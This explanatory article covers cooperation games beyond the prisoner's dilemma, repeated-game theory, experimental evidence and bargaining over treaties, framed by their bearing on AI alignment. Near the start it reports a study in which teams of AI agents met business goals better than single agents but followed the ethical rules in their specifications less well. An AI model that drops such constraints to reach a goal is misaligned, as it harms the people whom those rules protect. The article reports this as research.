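# Game-theoretic models of cooperation beyond the prisoner's dilemma, and what they imply for AI alignment

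## How do the stag hunt, chicken and other games differ from the prisoner's dilemma?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Many failures of cooperation have a different structure. Two partners may both want to work together but not trust each other to turn up. Two rivals may each wait for the other to give way, or two firms may agree that they need a common standard but disagree about whose to use. A different game models each of these cases, and a remedy that works in one may have no effect in another.

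These differences matter for AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A system rarely has only one party to satisfy. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists users, designers, companies and the people whom a system affects, and notes that a system can perform almost perfectly and still serve one group at the expense of others. Systems also meet other systems. When these respond to every move, according to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), getting the objective right no longer determines whether a system succeeds. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams of AI agents 12 tasks in business consulting and software development. The teams met their business goals better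 than single agents did, but followed the ethical rules in their models' specifications less well. The agents in a team shared a goal, so their interests did not conflict, but each reasoned about a narrow part of the task and dropped the wider constraints. When agents act for rival companies, or for users who want different things, their interests also conflict. Developers face the same difficulty among themselves, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, conclude that coalitions usually address AI risks better than single companies or countries.

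### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that hoped to apply game theory to nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, each serves a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, each serves only a token one.

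The suspects are the *players*. Each has two *strategies*: to cooperate, which here means staying silent, or to defect by confessing. Every combination of strategies gives each player a *payoff*, a number that stands for how much that player values the result. Four letters cover the possibilities. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating against a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma T is greater than R, R greater than P, and P greater than S. Let them be 3, 2, 1 and 0. Row's payoff stands first in each cell:

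| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best reply* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is Row's best reply either way, so it is a *dominant* strategy, and the same holds for Column. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

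An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, every outcome is Pareto-optimal except mutual defection, because mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 2. Each player is still tempted to defect because doing so raises their own payoff, whatever the other does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better. Row need not guess what Column will do, and even a sincere promise from Column changes nothing, since Row still earns more by defecting. The players don't have to be selfish either. The payoffs can stand for any goals, including charitable ones, as long as the two players' goals differ in a way that produces the dilemma.

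The games differ in two comparisons: T with R, which gives the best reply to a cooperator, and P with S, which gives the best reply to a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, both comparisons favour defection. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) shows how changing the ranking of payoffs turns one game into another. The equilibria listed here are those in which no player randomizes.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibria |
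|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Only Row defects; only Column defects |
| Concord | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Both cooperate |
| Deadlock | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Both defect |

### The stag hunt

Suppose that anyone who exploits a cooperator receives a penalty of 1.5, which lowers T from 3 to 1.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation, because 2 is more than 1.5, while defection remains the best reply to defection. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. But a player who doesn't trust the other to cooperate will defect to be safe.

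Let *p* be the probability a player assigns to the other player cooperating. Cooperating then yields 2*p* on average, and defecting yields 1.5*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, so cooperating makes sense only if *p* is at least that high. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect will defect, which is why game theorists call mutual defection the *risk-dominant* equilibrium in this game.

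Any penalty greater than 1 for defecting against a cooperator turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Players still need to trust each other because the penalty doesn't apply when both defect. If a penalty of 1.5 applied to every defection, the payoff for mutual defection (P) would drop to −0.5, below the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S), and cooperating would be the dominant strategy.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ clearly when the players move in turn. In the dilemma, the second player answers cooperation with defection, taking 3 instead of 2. The first player foresees this and defects. In the stag hunt, the second player does best to return cooperation, so the first can safely cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, moving in turn almost entirely resolves the stag hunt but does not resolve the dilemma.

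### Chicken

Chicken is the prisoner's dilemma with P and S exchanged, so mutual defection gives each player 0, the worst payoff, and cooperating with a defector gives 1. In the usual story, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can cooperate by swerving or defect by driving on. Biologists call the same game hawk-dove or snowdrift.

In chicken, the best reply is always the opposite of the other player's move. In each of the two equilibria, one player yields and gets 1 while the other gets 3. Mutual cooperation, at 2 each, is Pareto-optimal but unstable, because either player could gain by defecting. If both players hold out for the 3, they get nothing. A player who is certain that the other will defect has a reason to cooperate in chicken, but a reason to defect in a stag hunt.

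With these payoffs, the players' total is 4 whether both swerve or only one does. The total falls only if they collide, and otherwise they are competing over how to divide it.

Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, using what game theorists call a *mixed strategy*. If Column swerves half the time, Row earns 1.5 on average from either move and so has no reason to stop swerving half the time too. The same is true for Column. Two players who do this collide in a quarter of their encounters, and each averages less than the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

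Making both changes to the prisoner's dilemma, penalizing exploiters and swapping P and S, gives the game that Bruns calls Concord. Cooperating is then each player's best reply whatever the other does, so self-interested players cooperate. Chicken needs only the penalty on exploiters to become Concord.

### Games about which agreement to reach

Some games have no move that counts as defection. In a *pure coordination* game, both players want to make the same choice and do not care which. *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (McAdams, 2008), a law professor's case for using more kinds of games, gives the example of two guilty suspects who will go free if they tell the same alibi but never agreed on one. They could both say they were at home, at the cinema or on a hunting trip. Each shared alibi is an equally good equilibrium, so the suspects fail only if they choose different ones. A penalty would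 not help, since neither wants to deviate. They need a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both of them.

The *battle of the sexes*, also called Bach or Stravinsky, adds a conflict. Both players still want to match, but they have different favourites:

| | Column picks A | Column picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria and both are Pareto-optimal, but the players can disagree over which to choose and lose a lot as a result. In the mixed equilibrium, each player picks its own favourite three times in four. They match in only three cases out of eight, and each averages 0.75, less than the 1 that a player gets by giving in. McAdams uses the game to model bargaining and firms that need a common technical standard. It is the smallest example of a *bargaining problem*, a situation with several Pareto-optimal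 equilibria that the players rank differently. Chicken is also a bargaining problem, but its players have to make different moves, and it has an even split that neither has reason to keep to.

*Deadlock* swaps the values of R and P in the original dilemma. Defecting is still dominant, but mutual defection now gives each player 2 and mutual cooperation gives each 1. Stanford University's *Other Dilemmas* illustrates it with two countries that fail to reach an arms control agreement because neither wants to disarm. Both players prefer this outcome to mutual cooperation, so neither regards it as a failure. An outsider who sees only that both sides defected cannot tell deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma, and may offer them an agreement that neither wants.

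*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, matches most of these games to safety problems. It treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as coordination or a battle of the sexes. These matches are plausible, but they depend on how the parties rank the outcomes, and two developers in the same race may rank them differently.

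### How many two-by-two games there are

A game with two players and two strategies each has four outcomes. Each player can rank these in 24 ways without ties, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible games. They are called *strict ordinal* games, and only the order of the payoffs counts in them. Swapping the rows, the columns or both changes only the order in which the strategies are listed. Each game therefore appears in four versions, which leaves 144 distinct games, as *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) sets out.

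Of the 144 games, 12 are symmetric, meaning that the players are in identical positions. The other 132 form 66 pairs, whose members differ only in which player has which role. Counting each pair once gives 66 + 12 = 78 games, the breakdown in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023). Rapoport and Guyer counted 78 in their 1966 taxonomy, while Goforth and Robinson, who arranged the games in a "periodic table" of twelve rows and twelve columns, counted both members of each pair and got 144. The totals are easy to mix up. Cobben and colleagues, for example, credit the 144 to Rapoport and Guyer.

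The two comparisons from the prisoner's dilemma divide the twelve symmetric games into three groups. Six games have a dominant strategy. Three are like the stag hunt, where each player does best to copy the other, and three are like chicken, where each does best to do the opposite. The strict form of the battle of the sexes belongs with chicken if the strategies are labelled "insist on my favourite" and "accept yours". According to *TMGBench* (2024), a set of strategic reasoning tests for language models, 108 of all 144 games have one equilibrium, 18 have two, and 18 have none unless the players randomize.

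*Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), which extends Rapoport and Guyer's taxonomy, counts 726 ordinal games, of which 648 contain ties, including the battle of the sexes matrix above. In the original taxonomy of 78 games without ties, the prisoner's dilemma has a category to itself. Its only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than if they had both cooperated, and neither can get the other to change strategy by switching or threatening to switch. This structure is unusual among the 78 games, but counting matrices doesn't show how often people face each one.

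### An older argument over the right game

Philosophers described several of these situations two centuries before anyone drew the matrices. Rousseau imagined hunters who could catch a deer only if all stayed at their posts, but who would leave if a hare came within reach. Hume wrote of two men in a boat who get nowhere unless both row, and of neighbours who could agree to drain a shared meadow, though a thousand people could hardly do so. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reads all three as stag hunts. But Hume also described a prisoner's dilemma played in turn, in which two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a day's help. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) became a founding work on coordination, and in 1967 the economist Amartya Sen gave the stag hunt its other name, the assurance game.

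McAdams searched a database of law journals in 2008 and found 3,051 documents that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, against 243 for the stag hunt, chicken and the battle of the sexes combined. Some of the 3,051 misidentified the game. Several articles call a bank run a classic prisoner's dilemma, although a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in has no reason to withdraw. Others say that both prisoners go free if both keep silent, which makes silence the best reply to silence and the game a stag hunt. McAdams suspects that the dilemma attracts lawyers because its single equilibrium gives a clear prediction and because a legal sanction can make everyone better off. When a game has several equilibria, the payoffs alone do not determine what happens, so history and culture become part of the explanation.

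Robert Sugden, Ken Binmore and other critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia make a more basic objection. They hold that the true prisoner's dilemma cannot model how people come to cooperate, because cooperation is not an equilibrium in it and the problem has no solution. Skyrms proposes the stag hunt as the model of the social contract on similar grounds. He argues that life without the contract must be stable, since otherwise there would be nothing to overcome, and that life under the contract must also be stable for it to last.

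## What does a prisoner's dilemma become when it is repeated?

The suspects in Tucker's story face each other once. Firms, neighbours and states usually meet again, and a player who expects this can respond to a defection later. Game theorists call this prospect the *shadow of the future*. It can make cooperation an equilibrium, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It also creates many cooperative equilibria, some better for one player and some for the other, so the players have something to bargain over.

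### From dilemma to stag hunt

The dilemma from the last section, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, becomes a repeated game if there is a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. The game then lasts four rounds on average. A strategy now has to specify a move for every possible history of earlier rounds. Two examples are *always defect*, which defects in every round, whatever the other player does, and *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good.

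Two grim-trigger players cooperate throughout and expect 2 × 4 = 8 points each. A constant defector who meets a grim-trigger player gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the three expected later rounds, for a total of 6. The grim-trigger player gets 0 in the first round and the same 3 points after that. Two constant defectors expect 4 points each.

| | Column: grim trigger | Column: always defect |
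|---|---|---|
| **Row: grim trigger** | 8, 8 | 3, 6 |
| **Row: always defect** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Grim trigger is now the best reply to grim trigger (a payoff of 8 rather than 6), while defecting is still the best reply to a constant defector (4 rather than 3), so the game is a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that the other player uses grim trigger, using it yields 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and always defecting yields 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting when *p* is at least one third.

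Repetition works like the penalty on exploiters in the last section. A defector gains 1 point immediately and then loses 1 point in each of three expected rounds, because the grim-trigger player stops cooperating. Nobody outside the game has to impose this penalty. *Tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, produces the same table because it responds to a constant defector as grim trigger does.

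How far the game changes depends on the continuation probability, which economists write as δ:

| δ | Expected rounds | Two grim-trigger players get | A defector gets against grim trigger | Chance of cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 | Cooperating never pays |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Certainty |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 1/9 |

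When the chance of another round is 0.25, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.6, cooperating requires as much trust as in the stag hunt in the last section, and at 0.9 it requires very little. Patience has the same effect as a high chance of another round. A player who is sure of further rounds, but values each round's payoff at 75 percent of the one before, gets the same totals as in the worked example.

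### The two thresholds

Subtracting P from each payoff and dividing by R − P puts any prisoner's dilemma on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 + *g*, where *g* = (T − R)/(R − P) is the extra gain from exploiting someone. Cooperating with a defector yields −*l*, where *l* = (P − S)/(R − P) is the loss from being exploited. In the example, *g* and *l* are both 1.

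Two grim-trigger players now expect 1/(1 − δ) each. A defector who meets one gets 1 + *g* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g*, or δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

This condition takes for granted that the other player will cooperate until betrayed. The test for risk dominance gives each of the other player's plans a probability of one half. Grim trigger then yields half of 1/(1 − δ) minus half of *l*, and always defecting yields half of 1 + *g*. Grim trigger is therefore risk-dominant when

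1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g* + *l*, or δ ≥ (*g* + *l*)/(1 + *g* + *l*).

In the example, cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 1/2 and risk-dominant at δ = 2/3. For any δ above the first threshold, the chance of cooperation that a player needs to see before cooperating is

(1 − δ)*l* / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + *g* − *l*)].

The loss *l* has no effect on the first threshold. Economists had commonly modelled cartels and other informal agreements as repeated dilemmas and checked only whether cooperation was an equilibrium, so they did not take a betrayed player's losses into account. In an earlier version of *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski found that constant defection risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium for a sizeable range of payoffs and discount factors, so they called cooperation "often implausible". In the published version, Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) measure the risk of a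 cooperative equilibrium by comparing it with the safe equilibrium in which everybody defects. Comparing two plans at a time ignores infinitely many others, so the second threshold is a rule of thumb, and its usefulness depends on whether it predicts what people do.

### How people play the repeated game

Experimenters can set the continuation probability directly by having a computer draw a random number after each round to decide whether the pair will play another. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978 and found a weak effect, with first-round cooperation rising only from 19 to 36 percent as δ rose from 0.105 to 0.895. But their subjects played just one repeated game under each set of conditions, against a programmed strategy. From 2005, experimenters let people play many repeated games, with a new partner in each. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely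 Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the data from 15 such papers, which cover 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Two thirds of the choices come from papers by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

From the pooled data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, for which *g* and *l* are both 0.5:

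| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the shadow of the future, in the direction the theory predicts, while beginners hardly respond to it. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium only when δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.105, defecting is therefore the only equilibrium, and people gradually learn to defect.

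One of the pooled experiments, by Anna Dreber and colleagues, used the game worked out above, with *g* and *l* both 1 and δ at 0.75. Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates that 40 percent of its subjects played tit for tat, 21 percent played grim trigger and 30 percent always defected. The remaining 9 percent defected first and then copied their partner. A second group played with *g* and *l* both 2, which raises the chance of a cooperative partner that a player needs for cooperation to be worthwhile from one third to two thirds. In that group, 64 percent always defected. The two groups had only 50 people in total, but always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat also account for most of how people play in the larger data set.

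Tit for tat is popular even though its threat to retaliate is not fully credible. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by mistake. If the victim retaliates, as tit for tat requires, the two then take turns exploiting each other, and the victim's expected total from that point is about 6.9 in the worked example. If the victim overlooked the mistake, that total would be 8. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if carrying out every threat in it would be in the interest of the player who made it. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect when δ is high enough, but tit for tat generally is not.

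Cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game and still be rare. By the fifteenth repeated game, 53 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 17 percent where it was not. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, the figure was 63 percent, compared with 20 percent where it was not. In games where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in a single dilemma. Cooperation rates also varied widely among games where cooperation was an equilibrium. The great majority of subjects cooperated when *g* and *l* were one third and δ was 0.875, but very few did when *l* was 8.

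An earlier experiment shows the gradient more clearly. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students each play between 23 and 77 repeated games. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, while R and δ varied from group to group. The table compares the chance of cooperation that a player needed to see with the share of first rounds in which players cooperated.

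| R | Chance needed, δ = 0.5 | Cooperation, δ = 0.5 | Chance needed, δ = 0.75 | Cooperation, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Never pays | 10% | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 72% | 19% | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 38% | 39% | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation is risk-dominant when a player needs less than a 50 percent chance that the other will cooperate to make cooperating worthwhile. It was risk-dominant when the chance needed was 38 percent, but most players still opened by defecting. In three of the nine risk-dominant sessions, cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first. The only level at which every session reached a high rate of cooperation was 16 percent. To become common, cooperation has to be robust to *strategic uncertainty* (doubt about what the other player will do). It must be the better choice even for someone who thinks the other player is quite unlikely to cooperate.

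Players form these expectations from experience. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their last one had opened by cooperating, and they also cooperated more after a game that happened to run long. A few early encounters could therefore move a group that starts near the dividing line toward cooperation or away from it. Personal traits seem to matter less, since Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and gender, patience, altruism or attitude to risk in games where cooperation was an equilibrium. When Dreber and colleagues asked their subjects why they had cooperated, most said it was mainly to earn the most points in the long run.

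Letting players talk is a sharper test of whether repetition has produced a stag hunt, because a promise can lead both players to cooperate in a stag hunt but gives them no reason to in a true prisoner's dilemma. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2023) examined conditions under which cooperation was an equilibrium but hard to reach. Fewer than 1 percent of players kept cooperating without communication, compared with 80 percent when they could exchange messages freely before the game. The messages stopped helping once the discount factor was lowered so far that cooperation was no longer a robust equilibrium.

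The same researchers found that cooperation is harder with more players, as probability would suggest. Suppose a player will cooperate only if there is at least a one-third chance that everyone else will. A single partner must then be at least 33 percent likely to cooperate, while three partners who decide independently must each be at least 69 percent likely. Adding players also made cooperation harder for the pricing algorithms that Boczoń and colleagues tested in the same games.

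### Many deals to choose from

Always defect and grim trigger are only two of the infinitely many plans a repeated game allows. According to the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible average payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's four outcomes produces them. In the dilemma, a player can always secure at least P, here 1 point a round, by defecting every time. Such players can therefore sustain any feasible average payoffs that give both of them more than 1.

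The LessWrong essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (Demski, 2020) works through an unequal deal. Alice announces that she will cooperate two thirds of the time. She demands that Bob always cooperate, and threatens never to cooperate again if he ever defects. If Bob complies, both receive 2 points in two rounds out of three. In the other round, Alice receives 3 points and Bob receives nothing, so Alice averages 7/3 and Bob averages 4/3. Bob's average is less than the 2 he would get under full cooperation, but more than the 1 he would get if Alice carried out her threat.

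The same reasoning shows how patient Bob must be. Suppose that Alice picks her defecting rounds at random. If Bob defects once, he gains 1 point on average, but then loses a third of a point in every later round because his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1. He will comply only if he expects at least three more rounds, which requires δ to be at least 0.75. Under the equal deal, a defector loses a whole point in every later round, so one expected further round is enough and δ need only be 0.5. A longer future therefore makes harsher deals enforceable, up to a limit. If Alice cooperated less than half the time, Bob would average less than 1 point per round and would do better to defect, however long the game lasted.

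Bob can make the mirror-image demand. If each insists on a different deal and backs it with grim trigger, both threats go off and the two defect from then on. Setting aside the opening rounds, the average payoffs are:

| | Bob plays by Alice's deal | Bob plays by Bob's deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays by Alice's deal** | 7/3, 4/3 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice plays by Bob's deal** | 1, 1 | 4/3, 7/3 |

This is a battle of the sexes. In its mixed equilibrium, each player insists on the better deal 80 percent of the time. They agree 32 percent of the time and average 1.27 points each, less than the 1.33 that either could have had by giving in. The table leaves out the obvious compromise, full cooperation, which gives each player 2 points. Demski grants that it looks like the fair answer here, but only because the players are in identical positions. When players have different needs and different things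 to offer, several deals can look fair.

Some equilibria are bad for both players. Each player might cooperate in a small fraction of the rounds and threaten to stop entirely if the other does any less. Both then average slightly more than 1 point per round, and neither can gain by defecting. Demski suggests that players could escape such equilibria, since nobody has a reason to punish a partner for cooperating more than the deal requires. Two players unsure of each other's demands might therefore both cooperate generously. But a player known to accept any improvement will end up with poor terms, and one improvement can rule out another. It can then be reasonable to hold out for a better deal, and how far to hold out depends on the players' principle for dividing the gains.

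### Are most dilemmas really bargaining problems?

Demski concludes from this that most real prisoner's dilemmas resemble stag hunts, because they are repeated. A single prisoner's dilemma has no Pareto-optimal equilibrium, but the repeated game has both a Pareto-optimal equilibrium and a far worse one. It also has other Pareto-optimal equilibria that favour different players, and players who aim at different ones can finish worse off than under any of them. In this respect it resembles what Demski calls the Schelling pub, a battle of the sexes between two friends with different favourite pubs. The combined game is like a stag hunt with several stags, where the hunters must all choose the same one and anybody can leave to catch a rabbit. Reputation, enforceable contracts and knowing how the other player thinks can have the same effect as repetition.

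If this is right, people looking for ways to stop defection are often working on the easier part of the problem. Demski argues that once a group has agreed on what each member should do, even weak enforcement, such as a social norm, can usually hold it to the agreement. Reaching the agreement becomes harder as more parties join.

One reader of the essay asked whether a repeated prisoner's dilemma is still a prisoner's dilemma, since either game can be repeated. Demski replied that it is a different game, because players choose among plans that respond to earlier moves, and those plans have their own payoffs and equilibria.

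Another reader objected that human relationships do not last forever. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before then cannot encourage cooperation later, so neither has a reason to cooperate in that round either, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*, and it also applies if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the length is finite but unknown, for example if every round has the same chance of being the last. Kosoy added that if the players know the length but it is very large, cooperation is so close to an equilibrium that slightly imprecise players may settle on it. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects gains one point over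 cooperating throughout, or 0.01 per round.

Kosoy's first reply does not apply to a relationship with a firm upper limit, but the second does, and the experiments favour it. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in games of known length, people often cooperate early on, but cooperation collapses towards the end. It does not collapse this way in games with a random end.

A third reader tested the claim on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma and judged it right in four. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race all fitted the pub game well. In sport, an athlete deciding whether to take drugs faces a dilemma policed by an authority, but the sports bodies that write the rules have to bargain over them. Advertising remained a dilemma, because two rivals might both prefer to spend less but competition law forbids them to discuss it. One person's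 judgement of five textbook cases is slight evidence, but the exception is instructive because its players cannot talk.

Players can end up fighting harder over the terms of a more valuable partnership, because larger gains from cooperation make more unequal deals enforceable. If mutual cooperation were worth 1.1 points instead of 2, hardly any unequal deal would be enforceable, and the players would have little to argue about. At 999 points, almost any division would be enforceable, and each side's best and worst deals would be very far apart.

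The laboratory evidence supports the first half of Demski's argument better than the second. Subjects who fail to cooperate in repeated dilemmas mostly seem to doubt that their partner will cooperate. The common cooperative strategies, grim trigger and tit for tat, are both ways of reaching the equal outcome. But the experimenters gave both players the same payoffs and usually did not let them talk, so equal cooperation was an obvious focal point and there was little to bargain over. Evidence about unequal parties has to come from elsewhere, and scholars of international relations had been collecting it for some time.

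### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, had already noted that, because of the folk theorem, nearly any repeated mixed-motive game can become a bargaining problem. Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that any two-by-two matrix captures how states cooperate. In his two-phase model, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each is tempted to break it.

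Two states bargain over two possible treaties, *x* and *y*. A treaty *z* gives state 1 a benefit of *z* per year and state 2 a benefit of 1 − *z*. Because *x* is larger than *y*, state 1 wants *x* and state 2 wants *y*, but each prefers either treaty to none. While they disagree, state 1 loses *c*₁ per year and state 2 loses *c*₂. The bargaining is a *war of attrition*, in which both hold out until one accepts the other's preferred treaty. After that, a state that cheats receives *a* per year, where *a* is more than 1, until the other detects the cheating Δ years later. Both then defect and incur the yearly losses *c*₁ and *c*₂ again. The states discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, and a low *r* means a long shadow of the future.

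State 1 will keep to treaty *z* if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)],

and the condition for state 2 is the same with *c*₂ and 1 − *z*. Treaties are easier to enforce when states are patient, when they detect cheating quickly and when conflict is costly. A lopsided treaty is harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by breaking it, just as Bob needed more patience under Alice's deal than under an equal one.

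The bargaining phase responds to patience in the opposite way. If neither state gives in at once, the expected time to agreement is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent. The better treaty improves on conflict by a fifth more than the worse one does. The expected delay is one year, and the states have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within that year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the expected delay is two years and the chance of agreeing in the first year is 39 percent. At 1 percent, the expected delay is ten years. Halving the discount rate doubles both the detection lag that a given treaty can survive and the expected time the states take to reach one.

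Patient states have more to gain and less to lose by holding out for a better treaty, because they care more about the decades they will spend under it and less about one more year without it. The delay can be very wasteful. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, each state is indifferent between giving in at the start and waiting, so on average neither does better than if it had accepted the worse treaty on the first day.

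Fearon obtains the same effect when neither state knows how much the other loses from the conflict. By holding out, a state shows that it can bear its losses, and the less the states discount the future, the longer they must hold out to show it. The most restrictive assumption is that the states can choose between only two treaties. In standard bargaining models where they can offer any compromise, states that know each other's losses agree at once, whatever the discount rate. If they don't, some equilibria still have long delays and others do not. The model therefore shows that a long future can obstruct agreement, but not that it usually does.

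Trade negotiations fit the pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions only when the American delegation's authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Governments expected these agreements to last a long time, so they had reason to fight over the terms. They usually reach short-lived agreements, such as joint intervention to steady a currency, quickly.

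Fearon also applies the model to the nuclear arms race of the 1950s, which he reads as a war of attrition. Other scholars had concluded that American officials preferred racing to any agreement they could get, which would make the game deadlock. But in a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Distrust also mattered, because the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. Even after satellites could count missiles, however, the negotiators of the 1972 arms agreements struggled over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

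Fearon points out that these cases are a biased sample. States negotiate seriously only when they think they can enforce the result, so a researcher who studies negotiations will see many disputes over terms and few failures of enforcement. Fearon also could not measure governments' discount rates directly, and relied instead on how long each kind of agreement was likely to last. The historical evidence shows that bargaining over terms can block cooperation between patient parties, but not how often it does so compared with fear of cheating.

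### When the dilemma remains

Repetition changes the game only if a defector can expect to suffer for defecting. A defector can't expect that when the players will not, or probably will not, meet again. In the 2011 experiment, cooperation was not an equilibrium when R was 32 and δ was 0.5. In that treatment, first-round cooperation fell from 29 percent in the early games to under 6 percent once the players were experienced.

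Anonymity can have the same effect even when the game goes on. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with the payoffs of the worked example and δ at 0.9. Pairs who stayed together cooperated more as they gained experience. Other subjects changed partners every round within groups of 6 or 14 and never learned whom they were facing. Their cooperation fell to the level of a dilemma played once, although in theory such a group can sustain cooperation if everyone who meets a defection starts defecting too, since defection eventually spreads back to the person who started it. In a different experiment, anonymous groups of four kept cooperating, but the payoffs were so mild that many people would have cooperated in a single round. Information about a partner's past can restore some of the lost incentive. When Duffy and Ochs told subjects the average payoff in their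 partner's previous match, cooperation rose.

Players must also be able to tell whether their partner has defected. Hitoshi Matsushima and a colleague gave each subject a private and unreliable signal of the partner's move, in a game with little temptation to defect and a continuation probability of 0.967. When the signal was right 90 percent of the time, 78 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round. When it was right 60 percent of the time, 44 percent cooperated, about as many as Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect if the same people played only once.

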